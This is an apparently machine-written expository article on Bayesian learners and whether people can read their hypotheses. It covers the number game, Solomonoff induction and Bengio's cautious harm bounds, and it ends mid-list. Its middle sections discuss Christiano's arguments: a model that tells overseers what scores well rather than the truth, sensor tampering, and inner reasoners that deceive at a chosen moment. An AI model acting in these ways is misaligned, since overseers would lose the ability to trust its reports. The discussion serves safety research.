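# Readable hypotheses in Bayesian learning: whether people can understand what a probabilistic learner believes

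## What a Bayesian learner's hypotheses are, and what it takes to read one

A Bayesian learner is a person, a program or an idealised reasoner that considers many explanations of its data, gives each a probability, and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as more data come in. Each explanation is called a hypothesis, and it must be specific enough to assign a probability to every possible observation. The learner makes predictions by combining those of all its hypotheses, giving more weight to the more probable ones. Statisticians, psychologists and machine-learning researchers all use such models.

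A Bayesian learner's views consist of separate hypotheses, which people may want to read. For example, a doctor might want to read the explanation that a diagnostic model rates most probable before acting on its advice. A hypothesis may be a phrase like "even numbers", which is easy to read, or a list of thirty million numbers. A hypothesis is readable if a person can inspect it, connect it to things in the world and use it to work out predictions. It can meet some of these conditions and fail others, which is easiest to see after working through a learner small enough to check by hand.

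### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Tenenbaum had eight people play a guessing game. A short computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees one or more accepted numbers, drawn at random, and rates how likely the program is to accept others. When shown only 16, people were unsure, though they rated 8 as more likely than 9, and 17 as more likely than 87. When shown 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated every test number near 0 or near 1, according to whether it was a power of two. People settled on this concept even though the four examples do not logically imply it. Tenenbaum (1999), in *A Bayesian framework for concept learning*, put the number of logically possible concepts at a billion billion billion.

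In Tenenbaum's model of the game, the learner can consider 5,083 hypotheses, each of which is a set of numbers. Together they make up its hypothesis space. Some are mathematical: odd numbers, squares, primes, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers with the same last digit. The rest are intervals, such as the numbers from 30 to 45. Since 100 numbers have about 10^30 subsets, choosing this space already rules out nearly all of them.

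The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before any data. Tenenbaum gave half of it to the mathematical sets, in equal shares, and spread the other half over the intervals, with a preference for those of middling length. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data the learner has seen. If the program draws its examples evenly from a set of size |h|, each example has probability 1/|h|, and n examples together have probability (1/|h|)^n. If any example falls outside the set, the likelihood is zero. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the data X:

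p(h | X) = p(X | h) · p(h) / Σ p(X | h′) · p(h′)

The denominator sums over the whole hypothesis space and is the same for every hypothesis. We can therefore compare two hypotheses without it, by multiplying the ratio of their priors by the ratio of their likelihoods. Murphy's *Bayesian concept learning* (2006) works through several of the cases below.

| Hypothesis | Members | Likelihood of 16 | Likelihood of 16, 8, 2, 64 |
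|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1/50 | 0.00000016 |
| Powers of two, from 2 to 64 | 6 | 1/6 | 0.00077 |
| Powers of four | 3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 1/5 | 0.0016 |
| Powers of two except 4 and 32 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.0039 |

After 16 alone, the data favor "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. After all four examples, the ratio is (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1. Both rules allow all four examples, but four random draws from the even numbers would hardly ever all be powers of two. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. The examples favor smaller sets that contain them over larger ones, and the advantage multiplies with each example.

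The last two rows of the table show that the data alone can't settle which hypothesis is right. "Powers of two except 32" fits better than "powers of two" by (6/5)^4, or about 2 to 1. Dropping 4 as well leaves exactly the four numbers the player saw, and that set fits better than "powers of two" by about 5 to 1. In this game, the hypothesis that contains only the examples always has the highest likelihood.

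Only the prior keeps the learner from favouring such hypotheses. Suppose the learner considers only "powers of two" and the same rule without 32. With equal priors, it would give 32 a probability of about one third of belonging to the concept. If the plain rule starts out a hundred times more probable, that rises to about 98 per cent. Murphy justifies the low prior by calling the exception "conceptually unnatural", which is a judgement about human concepts that the modeller puts in by hand. The judgement also depends on the setting. Murphy notes that people would expect 400 sooner than 1183 if they were told that 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400 come from an arithmetic rule, but would expect the reverse if they were told that the numbers are healthy cholesterol levels.

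To predict, the learner uses posterior averaging. It asks every hypothesis in the space for the probability of a new observation and averages the answers, each weighted by its posterior:

p(y | X) = Σ p(y | h) · p(h | X)

Suppose the learner has only two hypotheses, "powers of two" and "even numbers", with equal priors. After it sees 16, their posteriors are 0.89 and 0.11. It therefore gives 32 a probability of 1, because both sets contain it, and 10 a probability of 0.11, because only the even numbers do. After the other three examples, the probability of 10 falls to about 1 in 4,800. The same method thus produces a graded guess after one example and something close to a firm rule after four.

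### Forms a hypothesis can take

A hypothesis in the number game is a set of numbers, and "powers of two" is a label for one such set. "Numbers from 2 to 99 with no odd factor above 1" describes the same set. Both descriptions give the same predictions, but the first is easier to read, so a hypothesis's readability depends on how it is worded.

Hypotheses are often logical rules. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) studies learners that sort coloured shapes by rules such as "blue or a circle" or "the largest blue object in the set". A grammar generates the rules, and shorter rules get a higher prior. Hypotheses can also be equations or inequalities. In one of Murphy's examples, a patient is healthy if cholesterol and insulin both lie within certain limits. Four numbers specify the hypothesis, and the sum in Bayes'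 rule becomes an integral over all possible limits. Piantadosi (2011) treats hypotheses as small programs that the learner builds from primitive functions, trading off each program's complexity against its fit to the data.

A sentence can also be a hypothesis, but it needs an interpreter, a person or model that assigns the probabilities. "Mostly round numbers", for example, is easy to understand but does not fix how probable 45 is. A neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can be a hypothesis as well. Any one setting of them fixes a probability for every output, and a Bayesian learner can spread its posterior over many such settings, but no phrase corresponds to any of them.

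### Learners that keep no list

Tenenbaum's model contains an explicit list of hypotheses, which one can print with the prior and posterior of each. Many systems that people describe in Bayesian terms have no such list. Lake and colleagues trained one such system, a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models), on 100,000 artificial number games. They generated each game by drawing a hypothesis from the prior of a number-game model with 5,084 hypotheses, then drawing numbers from that hypothesis. They trained the transformer to predict which further numbers belonged, and its predictions on 51 example sets kept aside for testing correlated with the Bayesian model's at 0.997.

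The trained network takes in the examples and a query and produces an answer in one pass, without summing over hypotheses. It behaves almost the same as a Bayesian learner that weighs 5,084 sets of numbers, but only the Bayesian learner comes with hypotheses that people can read. Agreement between their predictions, however close, cannot show whether anything inside the network corresponds to "multiples of ten".

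In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) used the Bayesian model only to describe o1-mini, an OpenAI language model, from the outside. They gave o1-mini 255 sets of examples, asked about every number from 1 to 100, and looked for the version of the Bayesian model that came closest to its answers. The best setting put all of the prior on mathematical rules, compared with 90 per cent for people. A variant with no prior and no averaging, which picks the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, came closer still. Its distance from o1-mini's answers was 0.42, on a scale from 0 for identical answers to 1 for entirely different ones, while the best fit to people had a distance of 0.30. o1-mini is an old model, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. Even a much better fit would only have been information about the fitted model, because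 the prior on rules is a number in the researchers' program and nobody located it in o1-mini.

People are in the same position. Tenenbaum offers his model as a computational-level account, which describes the problem people solve and what a good solution looks like. He suggests that separate brain circuits may approximate it. His data can be explained without assuming that anyone stores 5,083 sets of numbers in their head.

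### When the hypotheses are all computer programs

It would be convenient if the trouble lay only with implicit hypotheses, so that a learner with an explicit list was automatically readable. Solomonoff induction shows that this is wrong. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed to set prior probabilities by the length of the input that a universal computer, one able to run any program, needs in order to produce the data. In its simplest form the scheme takes every program p whose output begins with the data x, gives it the weight 2^(−length of p in bits), and adds up:

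P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

This Bayesian learner's hypotheses are all the programs that a universal computer can run. A program ten bits shorter than another starts out 1,024 times more probable. After the learner has seen a sequence x, the probability that the next symbol is a is P(xa)/P(x), where P(x) is the probability it assigned to x at the start. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), computable hypotheses cover essentially any conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg (2026) is more guarded in *Solomonoff induction*, pointing out that expecting only computable patterns is itself an assumption about the world, and one that is hard to assess.

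The mixture is attractive because, on any data, its total prediction error is guaranteed to exceed that of a hypothesis with prior weight w by at most −log w. Error here is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. For a 1,000-bit program, the extra error is at most 1,000 bits over the entire future.

However, nobody can run it. Sterkenburg gives a short argument for this, which goes back to Hilary Putnam. Suppose a computable predictor eventually got every computable sequence right. We could then build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and always writing down a symbol to which it gave at most one half. That sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never gets it right, so no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence. The theory's probabilities also depend on the choice of universal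 computer, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. For a given set of data, the probabilities from two such choices can differ by any factor. "Simple" in this theory means short in some chosen language, and people may not find anything simple in that language.

Still, every hypothesis in the space is completely explicit. It is a program, and anyone can look at the code (including the code of those that researchers fear would be dangerous to rely on). How far does looking get one? Research on Turing machines, the bare-bones computers of theory, which read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules, gives a discouraging answer. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, describe a machine known as Antihydra, with six internal states and two symbols. By their count there are 2.32 × 10^17 tables of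 that size, so 58 bits are enough to specify one, about as much as seven or eight typed characters. After a few opening steps, its behaviour comes down to two counters that begin at 0 and 4:

- If the second counter is even, say 2b, add 2 to the first and change the second to 3b + 2.
- If the second is odd, say 2b + 1, subtract 1 from the first and change the second to 3b + 3.
- If the second is odd and the first is already 0, halt.

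The counters run (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36), (7, 56), and so on. The list is easy to continue, but whether Antihydra ever halts "remains unknown". One possible hypothesis is the program that prints 0 for each pair in this list and switches to 1 if the machine halts. A reader can follow every instruction and compute the next few outputs. If odd and even values turn up about equally often, the first counter gains half a unit per step on average, so the reader can also make a good guess that the program never prints 1. But nobody can currently derive from the rules whether it does.

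Smaller machines are also difficult. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the behaviour of the five-state machines by going through 181,385,789 of them with computer-checked proofs. General methods dealt with nearly all of them, but 13 needed individual proofs. One of the 13 enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. A computer running a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed roughly 4 × 10^26. A prior that favours short programs doesn't help exclude such hypotheses, because they are all very short.

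### Three things a reader needs

People can inspect Antihydra but still can't predict what it will do, so whether people can read a hypothesis is more than one question. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) separates several conditions for a model to be interpretable, and three of them apply directly to hypotheses.

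One requirement is that the hypothesis must have a form its reader can reason about, such as a short rule or a weighted sum. Structural interpretability is readability that comes from how the parts fit together, regardless of what they are called. It depends on the reader. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a model that answers yes when exactly one of two switches is on. A student who can think only in weighted sums cannot represent this model, but a researcher who can also reason about a line that bends can do so easily.

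The parts must also stand for what the reader takes them to stand for, which is called naming interpretability. A variable named "red", for example, should respond to the things that people call red. Consider a decision tree that sorts photographs by checking whether one particular pixel is brighter than some threshold, then another pixel, and so on. Anyone can follow its steps, but Barbiero and colleagues count it as uninterpretable because single pixels don't correspond to any concept people have. Researchers disagree about how much good names add.

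Barbiero and colleagues also discuss use, meaning the reader's ability to predict the model's outputs. They regard this as essential but insufficient, partly because there are far too many possible inputs to check. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2^100 possible versions, about 10^30. Somebody who has watched a network for a week may guess its answers very well but has seen almost none of those cases, so confidence about the rest has to come from knowing how the model works. Similarly, a player may learn to forecast the number-game transformer very well without understanding how it works.

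Whether a hypothesis is readable doesn't depend on whether it is true. "Powers of two except 32" is probably false, but it is fully readable because it has a plain form, its parts mean what they appear to mean, and anybody can use it to make predictions.

### One hypothesis or the whole posterior

Even when every hypothesis is readable, a Bayesian learner predicts by averaging over them rather than by using any single one. In the number game, each hypothesis either contains a given number or leaves it out, but the learner's averaged answer is often somewhere between yes and no.

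How much a reader misses by looking only at the top hypothesis depends on how concentrated the posterior is. In the Bayesian model that Lake and colleagues used, the examples 8, 80 and 48 give "multiples of 8" a posterior of 0.89, so that hypothesis alone has most of the posterior weight. For 66 and 78, the top hypothesis is "multiples of 6", at 0.53, and nearly half of the weight is on other hypotheses. In two studies, models that used a single hypothesis also matched people's judgements less well. Tenenbaum's full average accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in his players' ratings, while a version that always used the smallest set containing the examples accounted for 47 per cent. When Bazigaran and Sohn replaced averaging with the single most probable hypothesis, the distance between model and people rose from 0.36 to 0.60.

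Printing the entire posterior is possible here, but it may not help much. Suppose the examples are 16, 23, 19 and 20. The leading hypotheses in Tenenbaum's model are intervals such as 16 to 23 and 15 to 24, which are nearly alike, and none has much weight. The hypothesis space has 1,248 intervals that contain all four numbers. A sensible person would summarize them as "numbers around 20", which is a fair description of the posterior even though it is not one of the hypotheses. But this summary leaves out how quickly the probability drops on either side of the examples, and a reader would need the intervals' weights to recover that.

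## Why unread hypotheses cause concern, and the case for managing without reading them

In the number game, leaving the intervals and their weights unread does little harm. Reading them matters more once people act on a learner's predictions, because hypotheses that agree about all the data so far can disagree about the next case. Some researchers conclude that people need to read the hypotheses. Others think a learner can allow for the disagreement with arithmetic on the posterior, without anyone reading them.

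### Same data, different predictions

"Powers of two" and "powers of two except 32" both fit the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, but only the first includes 32. One more example could settle which is right, but some other hypotheses can't be told apart by any amount of data of the same kind. Suppose a learner has a century of weather records in which the barometer falls before a storm. One hypothesis is that low air pressure causes both, and another is that falling barometers cause storms. The two can fit the records equally well, but only the second predicts a storm if somebody pushes the needle down by hand.

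In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio points out that even infinite observational data can be consistent with several causal models if nobody has tried all the interventions. Ordinary training tends to settle on one hypothesis that fits the data and ignore the rest. The resulting network can then be confidently wrong when the cases people use it on differ from those in its training data, which is called a distribution shift.

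The simplest reason for wanting to read hypotheses is that a reader can supply knowledge that isn't in the data. Anyone who read the two barometer hypotheses, for example, would know which to keep without waiting for an experiment. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Someone trains a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it forecasts the planets accurately many days ahead. Astronomers there could check the forecasts every night, but they would not have learned about gravity, and they would have little idea whether to trust the network about a comet.

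### Answers that nobody can check

The astronomers could check their prediction by waiting for the comet. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), worries about facts that people can't check even by waiting, which he calls inaccessible information. He counts information as accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right would also supply it. For example, what Alice will say next is accessible, but what she is thinking may be inaccessible, even if a model predicts her words by representing her thoughts. Similarly, anyone can check what a computer screen shows, but it is harder to check whether an intruder controls the computer.

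Suppose people train a capable model to answer both kinds of question. They score its checkable answers against the facts. For the rest, they can only score whether the answers sound plausible and fit together. Two policies would then do well in training:

- Work out what is true and say it.
- Work out which answer the overseer would score highest and say that.

Saying what is true and saying what looks right to the overseer give the same answers on checkable questions. On other questions, saying what looks right scores at least as well, and it scores better whenever the truth looks wrong to the overseer. The training data therefore can't favour honesty, and the choice between the policies depends on the learner's prior. Christiano argues that the prior may well favour saying what looks right, because that policy only has to swap one question for another that the model can already answer,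 whereas honest reporting needs extra machinery to turn the model's internal representations into words. If the prior halves with each extra bit of length, a difference of 30 bits, or about four typed characters, makes the shorter policy about a billion times more probable, and training doesn't change that ratio if both policies score equally.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a more physical version. People train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then search for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they keep showing happy people whatever is really happening. The model may well represent the tampering, since that helps it predict the footage, but it was trained only to output the predicted footage.

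One response is to avoid uncheckable questions. Christiano argues against this by comparing it to running a company entirely on metrics that are easy to test. The company's code would become unmaintainable and it would use up its customers' goodwill, but the metrics would look fine for a while. People who relied on such measures would also lose out to AI systems that could use the information the measures leave out.

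Other premises of the argument are weaker. It assumes that the learner can predict its overseer well. A weak learner can't, so training might favour honest answers at first, and they might persist, though Christiano is wary of relying on a model's ignorance. The argument also assumes a prior that counts the length of a policy but not its running time. Saying what looks right seems to take more computation than honesty, because the model has to work out the truth and then decide what to say about it. A prior that penalised running time could therefore favour honesty, although Christiano doubts that one can give up the preference for short hypotheses without making the learner worse. He doesn't estimate the difference in length, and if honest reporting were shorter, the conclusion would reverse. He calls the argument informal and thinks there is a reasonable chance of finding a way through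 its gaps. One possible way is to understand just enough about a network to tell the two policies apart, which requires much less than reading it fully.

### Hypotheses that contain reasoners

Christiano raises a related worry that a hypothesis in a very broad hypothesis space can itself be a learner with a better prior. For example, a prior might be defined over programs in a clumsy language that requires every character to be written ten times. A program of 1,000 characters then takes 10,000. An interpreter for a better language that would normally take 500 characters takes 5,000, but the original program can follow it in the better language, adding only 1,000. The total is 6,000 characters, so the learner will favour the version with the interpreter because it is shorter.

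The same can happen with reasoning. A reasoner that knows nothing about its particular world still knows at least that it exists and can think about the matter, which is more than "the data came from a random program". A program that contains such a reasoner may therefore beat programs that describe the world directly. The learner then generalises as the inner reasoner does, in a way nobody chose. If the inner reasoner has goals, it may predict well only while this serves them. Christiano's preferred remedy, which he calls learning the prior, is to give the outer learner a prior that people endorse, so that no inner reasoner has an advantage.

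In 2016, he applied the argument to Solomonoff induction, as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate entire universes with simple laws. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules and can produce very rich behaviour.
2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings with goals evolve.
3. Some of them realise that people elsewhere may use Solomonoff induction for important decisions, and that they could gain by influencing the predictions.
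4. They work out which places in their universe a short program would be likely to read its output from, and they arrange for accurate predictions to appear there.
5. Their program gains posterior weight as its predictions come true, until at some important moment they make a false one.

Such a program may be able to compete with an honest description of our world. The honest description has to specify our physics and then pick out one sensor on one planet, which takes many bits. The program has to specify only its own physics and where to read its output. Its inhabitants work out which sensor to predict, and they can ignore every place where nobody is making decisions. Christiano suggests that programs of this kind could plausibly start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the total weight, a handicap of only 20 to 30 bits.

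Critics reply that the inhabitants could never see the program's output. They would have no evidence about which events in their universe, if any, the program prints, so they could not deliberately control the predictions. Christiano answers that they could try many likely places at once with little effort, and that a camera on Earth is also a rather arbitrary place for a program to read from.

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a reassessment from 2025, takes the argument more seriously than its author once did. Solomonoff induction does not assume that the learner is a physical part of the world it predicts. It therefore treats the learner's location as surprising, which gives the simulated beings an opportunity to influence its predictions. The post also lists what the beings would need: a simple universe that produces life fairly early, a strong wish to influence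 other universes, a lot of computing power, and perhaps agreement with rivals with the same idea. It concludes that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

Readers of that post disagreed about whether Solomonoff's error guarantee settles the matter. If the true program is 1,000 bits long, the guarantee allows 1,000 bits of extra error. Giving a probability of 1 in 1,024 to something that then happens adds only 10 bits, so a reasoner could make a hundred such mistakes, and the guarantee does not restrict when they occur. A reasoner that makes one false prediction, at a moment it chooses, stays well within the limit.

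Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so this is weak evidence about systems people might build. But for those systems too, a good record of predictions does not reveal why a hypothesis predicts well. Inspecting the code might not reveal it either. The program in Christiano's scenario would be a few lines of physics, and the reasoners would appear only after it had run for a very long time.

### Computing caution from the posterior

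If hypotheses can be that hard to read, it would be better not to depend on reading them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask us to imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One of them has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If we ask each member how likely an action is to cause harm, the true probability can't be higher than the highest answer, so we can use that answer as an upper limit without understanding anyone's theory.

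In practice, hypotheses are not equally probable, so the learner has to decide which to consult. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) have the learner rank hypotheses by posterior weight and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses and makes the learner more cautious.

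Their learner imitates a person, the demonstrator, and its hypotheses are models of how that person chooses actions. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models it has kept assigns to that action. The rest of the time, it asks the demonstrator to choose. Suppose it has kept two models, one that gives braking a probability of 0.7 and steering 0.3, and another that gives each 0.5. The learner brakes with probability 0.5, steers with probability 0.3, and asks with the remaining 0.2. It never asks when the models agree completely.

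Cohen and colleagues tried this on an invented travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the agent. The clients quit if they notice that their recommendations come from the wrong probabilities. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average. No client quit in 20 runs.

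The method keeps the true model among its candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior probability. The travel-agent example used an α of 10^−14, so if all the models start out equally probable, the chance of ever losing the true one is at most about 5 in a billion. The theorem that limits queries is much weaker, capping the expected sum, over all time, of the cubed probability of asking. With these numbers the cap is about 2 × 10^50, which is far too high to limit queries in a run of 32,768 steps. Queries were rare in the experiment, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

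Cohen and colleagues also prove that events that are extremely unlikely when the demonstrator acts remain unlikely when the imitator acts, as long as the true model stays among those the imitator keeps and the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. The imitator needs no definition of harm because it only compares predicted actions, but it can only do what the demonstrator might have done.

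### A bound on harm

Bengio and colleagues extend the idea to systems that do more than imitate. Each hypothesis must assign a probability of harm to any proposed action, and the learner uses the highest probability among the hypotheses it has kept. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds that maximum for any action.

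The proof uses a quantity W, equal to 1 divided by the posterior of the true hypothesis. W does not rise on average as data come in, because the truth generates the data. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. The chance that such a price ever rises a hundredfold is at most 1 in 100, because otherwise one could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it if the price got that high. In the same way, the chance that the posterior of the true hypothesis ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, the true hypothesis has a weight greater than α and belongs to the kept set whatever the other weights are, so the highest answer in that set can't be lower than the true answer.

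The proof allows for dependent observations and a changing environment, but it requires the true hypothesis to be in the space and α to be small compared with that hypothesis's prior, which nobody knows. Cohen and colleagues cannot give general guidance on choosing α, and they accept that a computational model of a real person will never match the person exactly.

A simulation by Bengio and colleagues shows how this caution can reduce reward. An agent chooses repeatedly among ten options without knowing which of 1,024 possible reward rules applies. A reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode, so the agent is drawn towards the options that endanger it. When α is near 0, the safety rule forbids almost everything, and the agent rarely dies but earns little reward. When α is near 1, the safety rule forbids little, and the agent often dies. At values in between,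 the safety rule performs about as well as a rule that averages the harm probabilities. Since every reward rule starts with a prior of 1/1,024, a guarantee that holds 95 per cent of the time needs an α below 0.00005, which is so close to 0 that the safety rule forbids almost everything.

### What a reader could add

Reading might help, for example, when a medical system has three hypotheses about a drug it is considering for a patient.

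| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Chance of harm | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

The average chance of harm is about 0.065, and nearly all of it comes from C. If the system drops hypotheses with less than a quarter of the top weight, it keeps A and B, and the worst case is 0.02. If the cutoff is a tenth of the top weight, it keeps C too, and the worst case is 0.6. The rule in the harm bound compares each weight with a running total rather than with the top weight, but it behaves similarly. An α of 0.2 gives a worst case of 0.02, and an α of 0.1 gives 0.6. The decision about the drug therefore depends largely on the cutoff or α, and there is no settled method for choosing either.

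Suppose a doctor can read C, the hypothesis that the drug damages the liver in people who take a certain common painkiller. This patient takes that painkiller, so the doctor could stop it or order a liver test. Or the doctor might know that all the cases of liver damage came from one clinic that had mixed up the labels of two drugs, and so rule out C. The average would then fall to about 0.005.

Someone who defends acting cautiously without reading the hypotheses can answer much of this. A program could also search for safer variants of the treatment by computing what all three hypotheses predict for each one, and it could pick the test for which their predictions differ most. If the clinic's mistake had been recorded in the data, the posterior would already reflect it, so the doctor's contribution is knowledge that nobody thought to record. Doctors can also make a mistake that the cautious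 rule can't, which is to dismiss a hypothesis because it is inconvenient. A doctor who rejects C because it sounds far-fetched cuts the estimated risk by a factor of twelve, even if C is true.

The rule can even handle a version of the camera problem. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses that differ only in what they count as harm. One counts harm that occurs, and the other counts harm that appears in the system's records. While the records are accurate, both hypotheses predict the same data, so their relative weights stay as the prior set them. If the records ever fail, the hypothesis about records will gain weight over the other. With a small enough α, however, the system keeps both hypotheses until the first failure. If the hypothesis about real harm also counts tampering with the records as harm, the system can refuse the first act of tampering without anyone having to read either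 hypothesis.

### When the prior is on the wrong hypotheses

All of this depends on the hypothesis about real harm having enough prior weight, which Christiano doubts. If it is 30 bits longer than the hypothesis about records, it has about a billionth of the weight, and α must be below a billionth to keep it. At that setting, the system also keeps every other hypothesis with a similar weight, including many that predict harm from harmless actions. Critics of Bengio's programme have raised this objection, arguing that if most of the prior weight is on hypotheses that generalise badly, then averaging, sampling and caution all have the same problem.

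A practical system can't consult the entire posterior, so it might train several networks and treat them as samples from it. If hypotheses that generalise well have 1 per cent of the posterior, five independent samples include one of them only about 5 per cent of the time. It would take about 300 samples to raise that to 95 per cent, and a rule that lets any one of so many hypotheses block an action may never allow any. The usual reply is that hypotheses which differ in detail often agree on what matters. For example, any particular floor plan for an unseen house is improbable, but nearly every plausible one has a door. This agreement doesn't help, however, when most of the hypotheses share the same mistake.

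The harm bound also needs each hypothesis to give a probability of harm. A network that predicts only camera footage doesn't give one, so someone would have to work out whether its internal state implies harm, which is the problem that being cautious without reading hypotheses was supposed to avoid. One could train a separate network to predict harm directly, but the harm estimates would then depend on how that network generalises. Judging harm is easier when the specification is narrow. For example, a detailed model of the human body could show whether a chemical is poisonous without modelling the rest of the world.

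Bengio considers missing hypotheses the most serious danger for a system that approximates the posterior with a neural network. Wrongly including a hypothesis makes the system too cautious at worst, but wrongly leaving out a probable one may lead it to rate a harmful action as safe with high confidence. Drawing more samples from the same network is unlikely to reveal the omission. His safety rule does not require anyone to read the hypotheses, but partly because of this danger, he wants them to translate into ordinary language and back with as little loss as possible. People could then check that the system had included the theories already in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only theories that humans have missed too.

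## Choosing a readable language of rules, equations or programs

If a learner's hypotheses are all written in a language people can already read, nobody has to translate them. Many statisticians and cognitive scientists choose a language of rules, equations or short programs, use everything it can express as the hypothesis space, and do ordinary Bayesian inference over that space. Tenenbaum's number game is a small example. Solomonoff induction also uses a language, but a mostly unreadable one. The designer therefore needs a language narrow enough to read but wide enough to contain a good explanation of the data.

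### Equations with probabilities

Equations are an obvious choice for science. The program in *A Bayesian machine scientist* (Guimerà, Reichardt and colleagues, 2020) takes a table of measurements and estimates the probability that each possible equation produced them. It stores an equation as a tree, with operations such as addition or sine where the tree branches, and variables and adjustable numbers, called parameters, at the tips. In the tree for c·x + sin(x), the plus sign is at the top, with a multiplication on one branch and a sine on the other. A tree can contain up to 50 symbols.

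For the prior, Guimerà and colleagues collected 4,080 formulas from Wikipedia's pages on scientific equations named after people and counted the operations in each. Newton's law of gravitation has two multiplications, one division and one square, for example, and the average formula has 0.312 additions. They then looked for a prior whose random equations would have the same average count of each operation, and the same average squared count, while assuming as little else as possible:

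p(f) ∝ exp[−Σ (α·n + β·n²)]

The sum runs over the types of operation. For each type, n is the number of times it appears in the equation f, and α and β are numbers fitted to the Wikipedia formulas. Equations unlike those on Wikipedia are still possible but have a lower prior probability.

This prior counts symbols without regard to their meaning, so it penalizes adding a length to a temperature only as much as adding two lengths. Guimerà and colleagues suggest including knowledge of what the symbols mean in the prior when it is available. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (Fox, Tran and colleagues, 2023) develops a prior specifically for adsorption, the process by which molecules stick to surfaces.

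The machine scientist gives each equation a score, L, that combines this prior with the equation's fit to the data D:

L(f) = B(f)/2 − log p(f)

B(f) = −2 log p(D | f, θ̂) + (k + 1) log N

Here N is the number of measurements, k is the number of parameters, and p(D | f, θ̂) is the likelihood when the parameters take their best-fitting values θ̂. The posterior is proportional to e^(−L), so an equation whose score L is one unit lower is about 2.7 times as probable. The term (k + 1) log N approximates the effect of averaging the likelihood over all possible parameter values, as Bayes' rule requires. An equation with many parameters may fit well at a few settings and badly at most others, and the average includes the bad settings too. The extra 1 is for the size of the measurement error, which the program also has to estimate. The approximation can fail when there are few measurements.

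Suppose we compare the constant y = a with the line y = a + b·x. The line has two operations, and we assume each adds 3 to −log p(f). If the line leaves half as much squared error as the constant and the errors follow a normal distribution, the line's score improves by (N/2) log 2.

| Part of the score | Constant, N = 10 | Line, N = 10 | Constant, N = 100 | Line, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (prior) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
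| Parameters | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Extra misfit | 3.5 | 0 | 34.7 | 0 |
| Total | 5.8 | 9.5 | 39.3 | 12.9 |

With ten measurements, the constant is about 40 times as probable as the line, although it fits worse. With a hundred, the line is about 280 billion times as probable as the constant, because the advantage of a better fit grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the penalties hardly grow. If x had no effect, a line fitted to a hundred points would still reduce the squared error by about 1 per cent by chance. That reduction is worth only half a unit, so the constant would be about 2,400 times as probable as the line.

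Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, tried a case like this on PySR, a popular program that evolves equations. The data were the number 31 plus noise, in twelve combinations of sample size and noise level. The machine scientist chose a constant every time, and PySR on its default settings never did. By default, PySR chooses the equation at which extra complexity brings the largest improvement, so it can't choose the simplest equation, which has nothing simpler to improve on. This is good evidence against that default rule, but not against every rival method, and Guimerà and Sales-Pardo also built the machine scientist.

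### Exploring the equations

There are far too many equations to score them all, so the machine scientist moves between them by random edits. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, give an example of each kind, starting from c·x₁:

- Change one symbol, which can give c + x₁.
- Add an operation at the top of the tree, which can give c·x₁ + x₂. The reverse edit removes one.
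- Replace a small block, which can give c·exp(x₂).

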